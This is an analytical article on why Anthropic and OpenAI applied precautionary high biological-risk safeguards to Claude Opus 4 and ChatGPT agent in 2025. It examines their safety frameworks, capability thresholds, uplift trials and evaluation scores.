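# What the precautionary biological-risk designations of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025 show about offensive AI capability

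## What is a precautionary high-risk designation?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 with protections it had not applied to any earlier product. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. Each company feared that its model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon, but neither claimed to have shown that it could.

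A precautionary high-risk designation is a developer's formal decision to apply stronger safeguards to a model, as if it has reached a named danger threshold, when the developer has not shown that it has but cannot rule it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers its tests of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, uses the phrase "precautionary, provisional action". OpenAI similarly acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but switched on the safeguards anyway. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, OpenAI had never before treated a launch this way in biology and chemistry.

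### The parts of a safety framework

Both decisions followed from a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states in advance which model abilities would concern it, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and has since described the principle behind it as one of "if-then" commitments, under which stronger protections follow if a model exceeds a certain capability. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Anthropic made its 2025 decision under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4 and which Anthropic has since revised. OpenAI made its decision under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*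 (2025), dated 15 April.

A framework begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what means, and which difficult steps a model could make easier. Anthropic focuses on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as those that could cause pandemics. It is less concerned with single answers than with help through long, multi-step work, where each stage requires knowledge and skill and often fails. OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability closely only if it can identify a plausible route to such harm, can measure the capability, and judges that the same people could not have caused the harm with the tools of 2021.

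The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. It then tests each new model for signs of that ability, and senior staff use the results to decide whether the model needs those safeguards.

The last step is to apply safeguards. Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and before May 2025 all of its models ran under ASL-2. ASL-2 includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against opportunistic thieves. According to Anthropic's announcement of the move to ASL-3, the new level adds classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time for a narrow class of weapons-related content, wider monitoring for misuse, and more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated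 attackers outside governments. OpenAI likewise requires protection against misuse and theft for a model with High capability, the lower of its two danger thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the measures for ChatGPT agent included refusals and automatic flags that send suspicious requests to expert reviewers.

### The two thresholds

Anthropic's threshold has the name CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's is High capability in its biological and chemical category.

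| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| What the help achieves | Significant assistance in obtaining, making or deploying a weapon | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create a known threat |
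| Baseline for comparison | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Resources the attacker has | Funding and up to one year | None stated in the definition |
| Next threshold up | CBRN-4: substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme | Critical: helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole production cycle without human intervention |

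The definitions closely resemble each other, and both describe help to a novice, a person with basic technical training but no specialist skill in the weapon concerned. They still leave some room for interpretation. The main text of Anthropic's policy refers to helping people create or obtain *and* deploy weapons, while the appendix with the detailed definition refers to helping them obtain, produce *or* deploy weapons. A model that helped only with production would clearly meet the second wording but might not meet the first. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps an unpublished list of capabilities of concern, which it treats as sensitive.

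The word "counterfactual" in OpenAI's definition means that the threshold concerns the help a model gives beyond what the same person could have managed without it. The baseline year fixes what "without it" means. OpenAI chose 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so everything a chatbot contributes counts as help. Anthropic chose 2023 because it wants to measure how much risk the current generations of frontier models create relative to that year. Under either definition, a model can cross the threshold while adding little to what people already get from a rival product or last year's model. The comparison is also awkward to carry out, as Anthropic admits in a footnote, because volunteers who serve as a comparison group in 2025 search the web of 2025, not that of the baseline year.

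### How developers measure help

The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. In an uplift trial, researchers split participants into two groups, give only one of them the model, and compare the results. If the group without the model scores 20 points out of 100 and the group with it scores 50, the uplift is 30 points, or a factor of 2.5. A gain of 20 points triples a score of 10 but multiplies a score of 60 by only 1.33. A large multiple may therefore reflect a weak comparison group as much as a strong model.

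Nobody can run the experiment the thresholds describe, in which novices try to make a real weapon, so developers rely on proxies. These include written plans, questions about laboratory problems, harmless tasks that need similar skills, and interviews in which biosecurity experts probe the model. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift on a proxy test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model.

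The companies do much of this testing on a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed. Anthropic requires tests on versions without the safety training that could hide an ability, because attackers may find a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards) or steal the weights. OpenAI asks for a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. A biology designation therefore describes the underlying model and does not measure what an ordinary customer can get from the product with its safeguards in place.

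Tests may understate a model's ability even if it never refuses, because testers may write poor prompts or give it the wrong tools, and people may later find better ways to use it. OpenAI therefore regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model from different points in its training. For Claude Opus 4, its report to decision-makers included every snapshot's scores, even those the final version did not match.

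Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations by what their scores can prove. A rule-out evaluation tests something any dangerous model would have to be able to do, so a low score shows that the model is below the threshold. For example, a model that fails basic virology questions can hardly guide a novice through the whole process. A high score proves much less, because a model may answer the questions well and still be of little use in a laboratory. It means only that the developer can't use this test to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

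A high score on a rule-in evaluation shows that the model has crossed the threshold. This type of evaluation sets a higher bar, requiring consistent, reliable performance on tasks close to the feared one. It usually involves an uplift trial with human participants, which makes it slower and harder to run. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out evaluations, but some have cutoffs for both. On one group of long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score under 50% as ruling the model out, a score over 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as requiring further evaluation.

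OpenAI instead divides its tests by the resources they require. It runs "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. These are automated tests with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions with outside experts, provide further evidence on whether the automated results are right.

### Who has to prove what

When a test is inconclusive, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's May 2025 policy puts the burden on showing that a model is safe enough for ASL-2. Full testing starts when a model is notably more capable than the last one fully tested, which the policy defines as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and fine-tune models. Anthropic must then establish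 that the new model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible techniques for improving it after training.

To make this showing under the policy, Anthropic has to make a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threats, and produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the necessary skills. It also has to demonstrate that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model, and it makes informal forecasts of how far scores will rise before the next round of tests. If Anthropic cannot make the showing, the policy commits it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which means upgrading to ASL-3 and checking that the model does not also need ASL-4.

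The wording dates from October 2024. Before then Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance, which it dropped because they may miss new risks or be too strict relative to the real threshold of concern. The affirmative case that replaced them is more flexible and leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads it. One internal team tests the model and writes a report, and a second team criticises the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, receive the decision and the evidence.

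Anthropic's announcement of the May decision is slightly inconsistent about whether the company had a choice. The company first states that its policy requires higher protections when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A few lines later, it explains that the policy allows it to err on the side of caution. The first description fits the policy better, because once Anthropic had concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4, the policy did not allow it to release the model under ASL-2.

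OpenAI's framework contains no equivalent rule. Under section 3.3, test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The decision on whether a model has reached a threshold draws on these results but also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how robust the tests are. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for a deep dive. If the automated tests stayed below their cutoffs, it may find that the model has not crossed the threshold. The section does not cover cases where the deep dives are also inconclusive, though its list of next steps is not exhaustive.

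The advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. So when OpenAI decided in July 2025 to *treat* ChatGPT agent as High, it was using a general discretion granted by the framework. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it without any single one looking important. The framework does commit the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding.

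### Three verdicts

After testing a model against a capability threshold, a developer can conclude that it has ruled the capability out, has not ruled it out, or has demonstrated it. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had ruled out CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2, and the higher CBRN-4 threshold for Claude Opus 4. It had not ruled out CBRN-3 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI likewise neither ruled out that ChatGPT agent had reached the High threshold nor claimed to have demonstrated it.

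"Ruled out" means that the developer considers the model far enough below the threshold, though the model may still give some help. "Not ruled out" is much broader. It applies to a model just short of the threshold, one that has crossed it without the tests confirming this, and one well below it whose developer lacks the evidence to show that. Anthropic foresaw the last case in a footnote to its policy, where it warns of a possibly "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction. In 2026, according to AI News, the company wrote of a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds.

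Anthropic would release a model under ASL-3 whether it had demonstrated a dangerous capability or merely could not rule one out, so the safety level alone does not show which is the case. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told reporters at the time that the company was not certain Claude Opus 4 posed severe bioweapon risks but had not ruled it out, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company also reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model had not passed the threshold, a condition that would make little sense if Anthropic had already demonstrated the capability.

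An offensive signal is an observation that should change our estimate of how likely it is that a model can help an attacker. It must occur more often, or less often, with models that can give such help than with models that cannot. A high score on a demanding rule-in evaluation is a strong signal because a model without the ability would seldom achieve it, whereas a high score on a quiz that harmless models also pass is a weak one. How strong a signal "not ruled out" is depends on how often a developer would reach that verdict about a model that could not help anyone make a weapon.

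## What did Anthropic find when it tested Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic published the results of ten biological tests of Claude Opus 4. Seven assess whether the model could help people who have basic training (the ASL-3 question), and three assess whether it could help a state programme (the ASL-4 question). Anthropic ran nearly all of them on Claude Sonnet 4 as well, and compared both models with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released under ASL-2 in February 2025. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the other two on long, multi-step tasks, but no better on a set of questions about biological weapons. Only one of its scores exceeded a danger threshold that the other two models stayed below.

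The ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published results concern only biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk, but Anthropic does not publish the results. It also withholds some biological thresholds and scores that it considers sensitive.

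### The planning trial

The test closest to the feared situation measured whether the model helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired outside participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply people for AI work, and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Each participant had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, including its research tools and extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

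The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%, compared with 42% ± 11% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4 (the rounded scores give 1.68× and 2.52×). Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5× or more would create significant additional risk.

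Claude Opus 4's 2.53× result was on the acceptable side of the 2.8× line, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The ratio would have reached 2.8× if the assisted group had averaged 70%, seven points more than it scored, or if the control group had averaged 22.5%. Groups of fewer than a dozen people often differ by a few points through chance, so nobody can say which side of the line the ratio falls on without an error margin.

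Anthropic does not state what "±" means in these scores. It could be a standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), a standard error (the typical error in the average), or a 95% confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true average).

Suppose it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or 4.3 points, which is 17.3% of the control group's score and 6.9% of the assisted group's. The usual approximation for a ratio of two averages combines these relative errors on a logarithmic scale:

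√(0.173² + 0.069²) = 0.186

The natural logarithm of 63/25 is 0.924. The 95% interval is therefore 0.924 ± 1.96 × 0.186, or 0.559 to 1.290, and converting back into ratios gives 1.7× to 3.6×. The same calculation for the other two meanings, and for Claude Sonnet 4, gives these results:

| If ± means | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation (nine per group) | 1.7× to 3.6× | 1.1× to 2.5× |
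| 95% confidence interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.5× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

All three intervals for Claude Opus 4 include 2.8×. The standard-error reading is the least plausible, because it implies a standard deviation of 39 points in a group of nine. Scores that average 25% can spread that widely only if most people get close to either zero or full marks. The approximation is rough for groups this small, and a more careful method would probably widen the intervals a little. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average is so low that an error of a few points is large in relative terms.

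The trial therefore could not establish whether the uplift was above or below the acceptable line, but it did show that the model helped people write better plans. The 38-point gap between the two groups is about four times its standard error if ± means a confidence interval, and about six times if it means a standard deviation.

Grading adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1× from two trials, in which the control groups averaged 24% and 27% and the assisted groups 50% and 57%. Deloitte later updated the rubric, and the figure for the same model fell to 1.53×. That drop was about twice the gap between 2.53× and 2.8×.

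### Why no model could reach the 5× line

The 5× line may also have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, noted that five times a baseline of 25% would be 125%. Anthropic does not say what the highest possible score is, but if it is 100%, a control group average of 25% limits the uplift to 4×, however good the model is. The control groups in the earlier trials had scored about the same, so Anthropic could have foreseen this.

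Anthropic also expressed the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean the difference between the two scores divided by the assisted group's score. On that definition, a 5× uplift equals 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so both forms set the same unreachable threshold. If it means simple subtraction, the assisted group would need to score 105%, which is also impossible. Anthropic may instead have been restating a threshold it registered in advance for Sonnet 3.7, which treated an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 capability. That threshold was reachable, and Claude Opus 4 missed it by 17 points. Anthropic had also said that scores below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. The group assisted by Opus 4 scored above 50%, and the group assisted by Sonnet 4 scored below it.

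The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic derived the 2.8× and 5× thresholds for a "real-world" uplift trial and then, to be conservative, adopted similar ones for written plans, which it considers a much weaker proxy. In a real-world trial, few novices would succeed without help, so a model that raised their success rate from 1% to 5% would provide 5× uplift. On a rubric that awards marks for each step, even the control group earns a quarter of the marks, which leaves much less room for large ratios. As a result, this trial could rule out the dangerous capability or fail to rule it out, but its ratio could not show that a model had it.

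### Better plans that still failed

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, meaning mistakes that would make the plan fail in reality. The groups with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the control group, so Claude Opus 4 brought people closer to a workable plan.

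It is unclear how reassuring that result is, because the participants had only two days, and a real attacker could take longer and correct mistakes. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a written plan tests. Anthropic had some early evidence on practical skill from a 2024 laboratory pilot, in which some participants used a version of Claude and the rest had only the internet. The pilot found no uplift, but it had only eight participants, the procedures were basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts think.

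### The other ASL-3 tests

The remaining tests include two long virology tasks, three sets of questions, a design test and interviews by experts. "Red-teaming" in the table means experts try to get harmful help from the model.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
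| Long virology task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology multiple choice | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above, slightly behind Sonnet 3.7 | Above, slightly ahead of Sonnet 3.7 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA-screening test | A complete design that also passes several screens | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench (four tasks) | Human level on all four | Behind Sonnet 4 on three | Near human level on three | At or above human level on three |
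| Expert red-teaming | None, a written judgement | Critical errors | Some improvement | Substantially more risk in some parts |

The two virology tasks test whether the model can do long pieces of work by itself as an agent, using software tools over many steps. It had to complete a process related to acquiring a virus, including both molecular design and laboratory protocols. Anthropic developed the tasks with Deloitte, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. Its addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly improved version released in August 2025, breaks down the Opus 4 scores. On task 1, Opus 4 scored 0.98 for molecular design and 0.85 for protocols, and on task 2 it scored 0.91 and 0.79. The overall scores match these numbers multiplied together, so a weakness in either part lowers the total. Most of the improvement over earlier models came from design,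 where the task 1 score is now close to the maximum.

Only the task 1 score, 0.83, fell in the range that rules a model in for ASL-3. Anthropic did not conclude that the score ruled Claude Opus 4 in, and wrote only that the results on both tasks increased its concern.

The 0.83 score on the virology tasks may overstate how much the model would help a novice. Anthropic labels it a "max of 5" score, which suggests that it kept the best of five attempts. The average would presumably be lower, though Anthropic does not report it. A novice with five different answers might not know which one to trust. Anthropic makes the same argument about a set of creative biology questions, on which Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 attempts. It treated the average as the fairer measure there because an attacker could not check which answers were correct.

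Anthropic also seems to have changed the task or its scoring between models while keeping the 50% and 80% thresholds, which makes it harder to know what crossing 80% means. The Claude Sonnet 3.7 system card reports a score of 69.7% on a virology task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than that on both tasks, yet Anthropic describes it as slightly better than Sonnet 3.7.

SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test covers practical laboratory problems and often includes images. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Claude Opus 4 beat this, but so did Sonnet 3.7 and the model before it, both of which Anthropic released under ASL-2. Anthropic therefore calls the test saturated. Ho and Berg disagree because the best published score at the time, 43.8% by OpenAI's o3,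 left plenty of room for improvement. The test can no longer rule a model out, because every recent model beats the expert average, but it can still track whether models are improving.

The weapons knowledge questions are the test most directly about biological weapons, and Claude Opus 4 scored about the same on them as Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions, and in summer 2024 Anthropic recorded how well novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with doctorates answered them. The threshold was matching or exceeding the experts on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did so on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. That difference means little, because experts grade the answers by hand and Anthropic considers the scores unreliable. Sonnet 3.7's own system card had reported its score as 17.

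DNA synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences, which is one obstacle an attacker would face. SecureBio's DNA-screening test measures whether a model can produce a design that is biologically workable and also passes this check. Every model could do one or the other, but none did both in any trial. Anthropic later found that it had plotted two of the scoring criteria incorrectly in the Claude 4 system card and published a corrected chart, but the overall result did not change.

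LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biological research from the research organisation FutureHouse. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on understanding protocols (0.68), DNA sequences (0.69) and molecular cloning (0.55). It scored 0.48 on reading figures, well below human level, so it did not meet the requirement to reach human level on all four. These results are weak evidence for or against dangerous capability. Anthropic had already stopped treating LAB-Bench as a valid rule-out test with Sonnet 3.7, and Ho and Berg point out that FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. For example, the protocol questions ask a model to find errors inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

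Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience red-teamed the models for three days, both with and without refusals, to judge whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but still performed poorly in other key parts. Some of Anthropic's outside testers also said that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. The experts were also less reassuring about the remaining errors. Anthropic wrote that critical errors would have prevented real-world success with Sonnet 3.7, but for the Claude 4 models it wrote that they would have done so "for many actors".

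### Why Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3

The planning trial, the long virology tasks and the expert red-teaming distinguish Claude Opus 4 from the models that Anthropic released under ASL-2. All three involve extended work, in which the model has to guide someone through many steps or complete them itself. The weapons knowledge questions and the DNA-screening test showed no clear progress, and the virology multiple-choice test showed only a little. Scores rose on three LAB-Bench tasks, but models can do well on LAB-Bench without being dangerous.

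This pattern matters because Anthropic worries mainly about sustained help. A model that knows no more about weapons than its predecessor could still be much more useful to a novice if it makes fewer mistakes over two days of work. The three results are not fully independent. Deloitte graded the plans, helped design the virology tasks and supplied the red-teamers, so a blind spot in its view of the problem could affect all three results. But Deloitte also wrote the knowledge questions, on which Opus 4 did not improve, so its involvement did not guarantee an alarming score.

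Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on key evaluations (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In the system card, it drew the same conclusion from the model's better biology knowledge in specific areas and better use of tools, alongside "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge". Anthropic had decided before these tests to protect its next model anyway, and it added that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

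Outperforming Sonnet 3.7 suggests that a model is near the threshold only if Sonnet 3.7 was already fairly close to it. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 "sufficiently far away" from ASL-3, but it had also seen some uplift in the planning trials and a virology score in the middle zone, which gave some grounds for thinking the model was close. A clearly better model could plausibly reach the threshold or fall short of it.

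### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Claude Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 by much less than Opus 4 did. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70×, against 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 under the same rubric. If the reported ± is a standard deviation, the upper end of Sonnet 4's 95% interval is 2.5×, below the 2.8× threshold. If the ± is a confidence interval, the upper end is 3.0×, slightly above the threshold. Deloitte's experts judged Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and considered its improvements too small to increase harm.

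However, its virology scores, 0.55 and 0.635, both fall in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true but does not show that it was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold, as the policy required. The decision therefore depended on the planning trial and the red-teaming.

The trial has a flaw because Anthropic used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the one it released. It planned further testing and did not expect the results to change its decision. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers rarely explain why results that often look strong indicate safety, especially for biological threats. Anthropic gives a better explanation for Sonnet 4, since two kinds of human evidence point the same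 way. But it doesn't explain why this evidence should outweigh the virology scores, or how much a more capable version might have changed it.

### Why Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic also had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. That level concerns models that could help state programmes, for example to design new weapons, so the tests involve harder and more original work. Anthropic described its thinking about this threat as preliminary but believed its models were still far from the threshold.

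The clearest evidence comes from six computational biology tasks that Anthropic built with the AI company Faculty, in which models had to analyse and design biological sequences using specialist software and large databases. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 all scored clearly below the threshold for ruling out ASL-4. On another, half of the answers from the two Claude 4 models scored above it, and on the last a substantial number did. Anthropic found that models sometimes got high scores by looking up or remembering published answers. Such scores would overstate the models' ability to do new research, which strengthens the case for ruling out ASL-4.

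SecureBio's creative biology questions ask about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 0.41 ± 0.1. The test has no set threshold. SecureBio's researchers expect human experts to score about 10%, and all three models scored far above that estimate. Anthropic counts a score similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a model is below ASL-4. It does not rely on this test alone because of what it calls a "frog-boiling effect", in which small improvements hide the crossing of an important threshold.

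In the final test, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days seeking help with weapons ideas and design from versions of Claude Opus 4 that did not refuse requests. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which had been judged significantly far from the ASL-4 threshold. This is one person's opinion, and it depends on the earlier judgement of Sonnet 3.7 being right. In August, Anthropic repeated the automated tests on Claude Opus 4.1. The model improved slightly on two of the six computational tasks and scored 0.48 on the creative questions, against 0.47 for Opus 4 in the same comparison. Anthropic did not repeat the expert interviews or the planning trial because it considered the new model only an incremental improvement.

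## What did OpenAI find when it tested ChatGPT agent?

OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent did about as well as earlier models on most biological questions, and better on tasks that required searching through many sources. The system card compares the model's scores with those of human experts, but gives no score that would have indicated High capability. OpenAI also published no trial like Anthropic's, in which novices worked with a model whose refusals had been removed. Its only test with novices used the product with its safeguards on, and the statistics from that test are easy to misread.

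ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025 without a High designation. It combines two earlier products: deep research, which reads many web sources and writes a report, and Operator, which controls a web browser. Much of what was new was therefore how the model could search and act.

### The argument from small gains

OpenAI based its decision on the view that small gains over models already "on the cusp" of High capability can add up to enough to cross that threshold. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss such gains. If a test can detect only differences of five points or more, and each new model gains two, no comparison between consecutive models would show any progress, but after five releases the newest model would be ten points ahead. Anthropic described the same worry as a "frog-boiling effect", and its policy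 measures progress from the last model it fully tested. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI's decision in *Risky Business* as a precaution that other developers could copy.

The argument depends on how close the earlier models were to the threshold, and OpenAI gives no measure of that distance. If they were well below it, one more small gain would not matter much, but if they were right beside it, o3 might already have crossed. The argument gives no reason for drawing the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, similarly complains that OpenAI has left it very unclear how its test results translate into risk and which results would concern it.

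According to *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a LessWrong forum post, Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he could not say for sure that the model could enable a novice, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, also of OpenAI, wrote that a model counts as High if it could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". Her standard is looser than the written threshold, which requires the model to give novices meaningful help. Fortune reported that the High rating means the model can give such help, which OpenAI had not claimed.

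### Four sets of questions

OpenAI first ran four automated tests of biological knowledge. Where the table includes expert scores, OpenAI reports either individual scores or a "consensus" score. For the tacit knowledge test, the consensus score is what a panel would get by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

| Test | Format | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
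| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on five stages of making a threat | None given | Above 20% on every stage, as was o3 with browsing |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% on average | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Highest of the models, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |

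ChatGPT agent showed no gain on SecureBio's virology questions, even with its refusals removed and web access on. Every model OpenAI tested, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the human average of 40%, so the test could not show whether the new model was more dangerous than the old ones. That average is also hard to reconcile with the 22.1% that expert virologists scored on SecureBio's test in Anthropic's comparison, a figure OpenAI itself used when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The 22.1% figure depends on SecureBio's all-or-nothing marking, so OpenAI most likely scored the questions more leniently in 2025.

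ProtocolQA gives some evidence that ChatGPT agent was below expert level. OpenAI took the LAB-Bench questions about faulty protocols, removed the answer options, and also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model but lower than the median scientist. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, which would have just beaten the median, but that score fell after OpenAI did more to stop the model from finding the answers online.

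In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the best of the updated models scored 44.14% on ProtocolQA, just above the median scientist and still well below 54%, even though models improved a great deal on other tests during that year. Either ProtocolQA measures a skill that models are slow to learn, or something about the questions or the grading holds scores down. A problem with the questions or grading would make a low score less reassuring. OpenAI also changed its description of the 54% figure, calling it the experts' consensus in 2025 and the 80th-percentile expert score in 2026.

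Every model beat the 80th-percentile expert on the tacit knowledge questions, but none beat the expert consensus. OpenAI wrote these questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to cover things that people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing others who have. The questions had never been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI says the set has only 60 questions, with four options each, so the 17 points between the two expert scores amount to about ten questions. The random error on any one model's score would be around 12 points either way.

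In the two troubleshooting tests, the model did worse than a typical scientist on ProtocolQA but better than most on the tacit knowledge set. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since ProtocolQA requires short answers and the tacit knowledge set is multiple choice. With four options, guessing alone earns 25%, and it's easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. A novice whose experiment has failed has no options to choose from, so the short-answer format is closer to the help that the threshold describes.

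By 2026, OpenAI had set a threshold score on each of four biological tests to indicate High capability. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded three of them, and OpenAI continued to treat it as High. ChatGPT agent could have exceeded two at most, because it scored below the thresholds of 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on tacit knowledge. On scores alone, the case for a High designation would have been weaker in July 2025 than in August 2026, so the earlier designation depended more on OpenAI's judgement about accumulated gains.

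### Where searching made a difference

Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through the ChatGPT interface. According to OpenAI, they found that it performed at roughly the level of o3, but did better on tasks that benefit from finding and comparing many sources. SecureBio thought this advantage gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that a malicious actor would find particularly useful.

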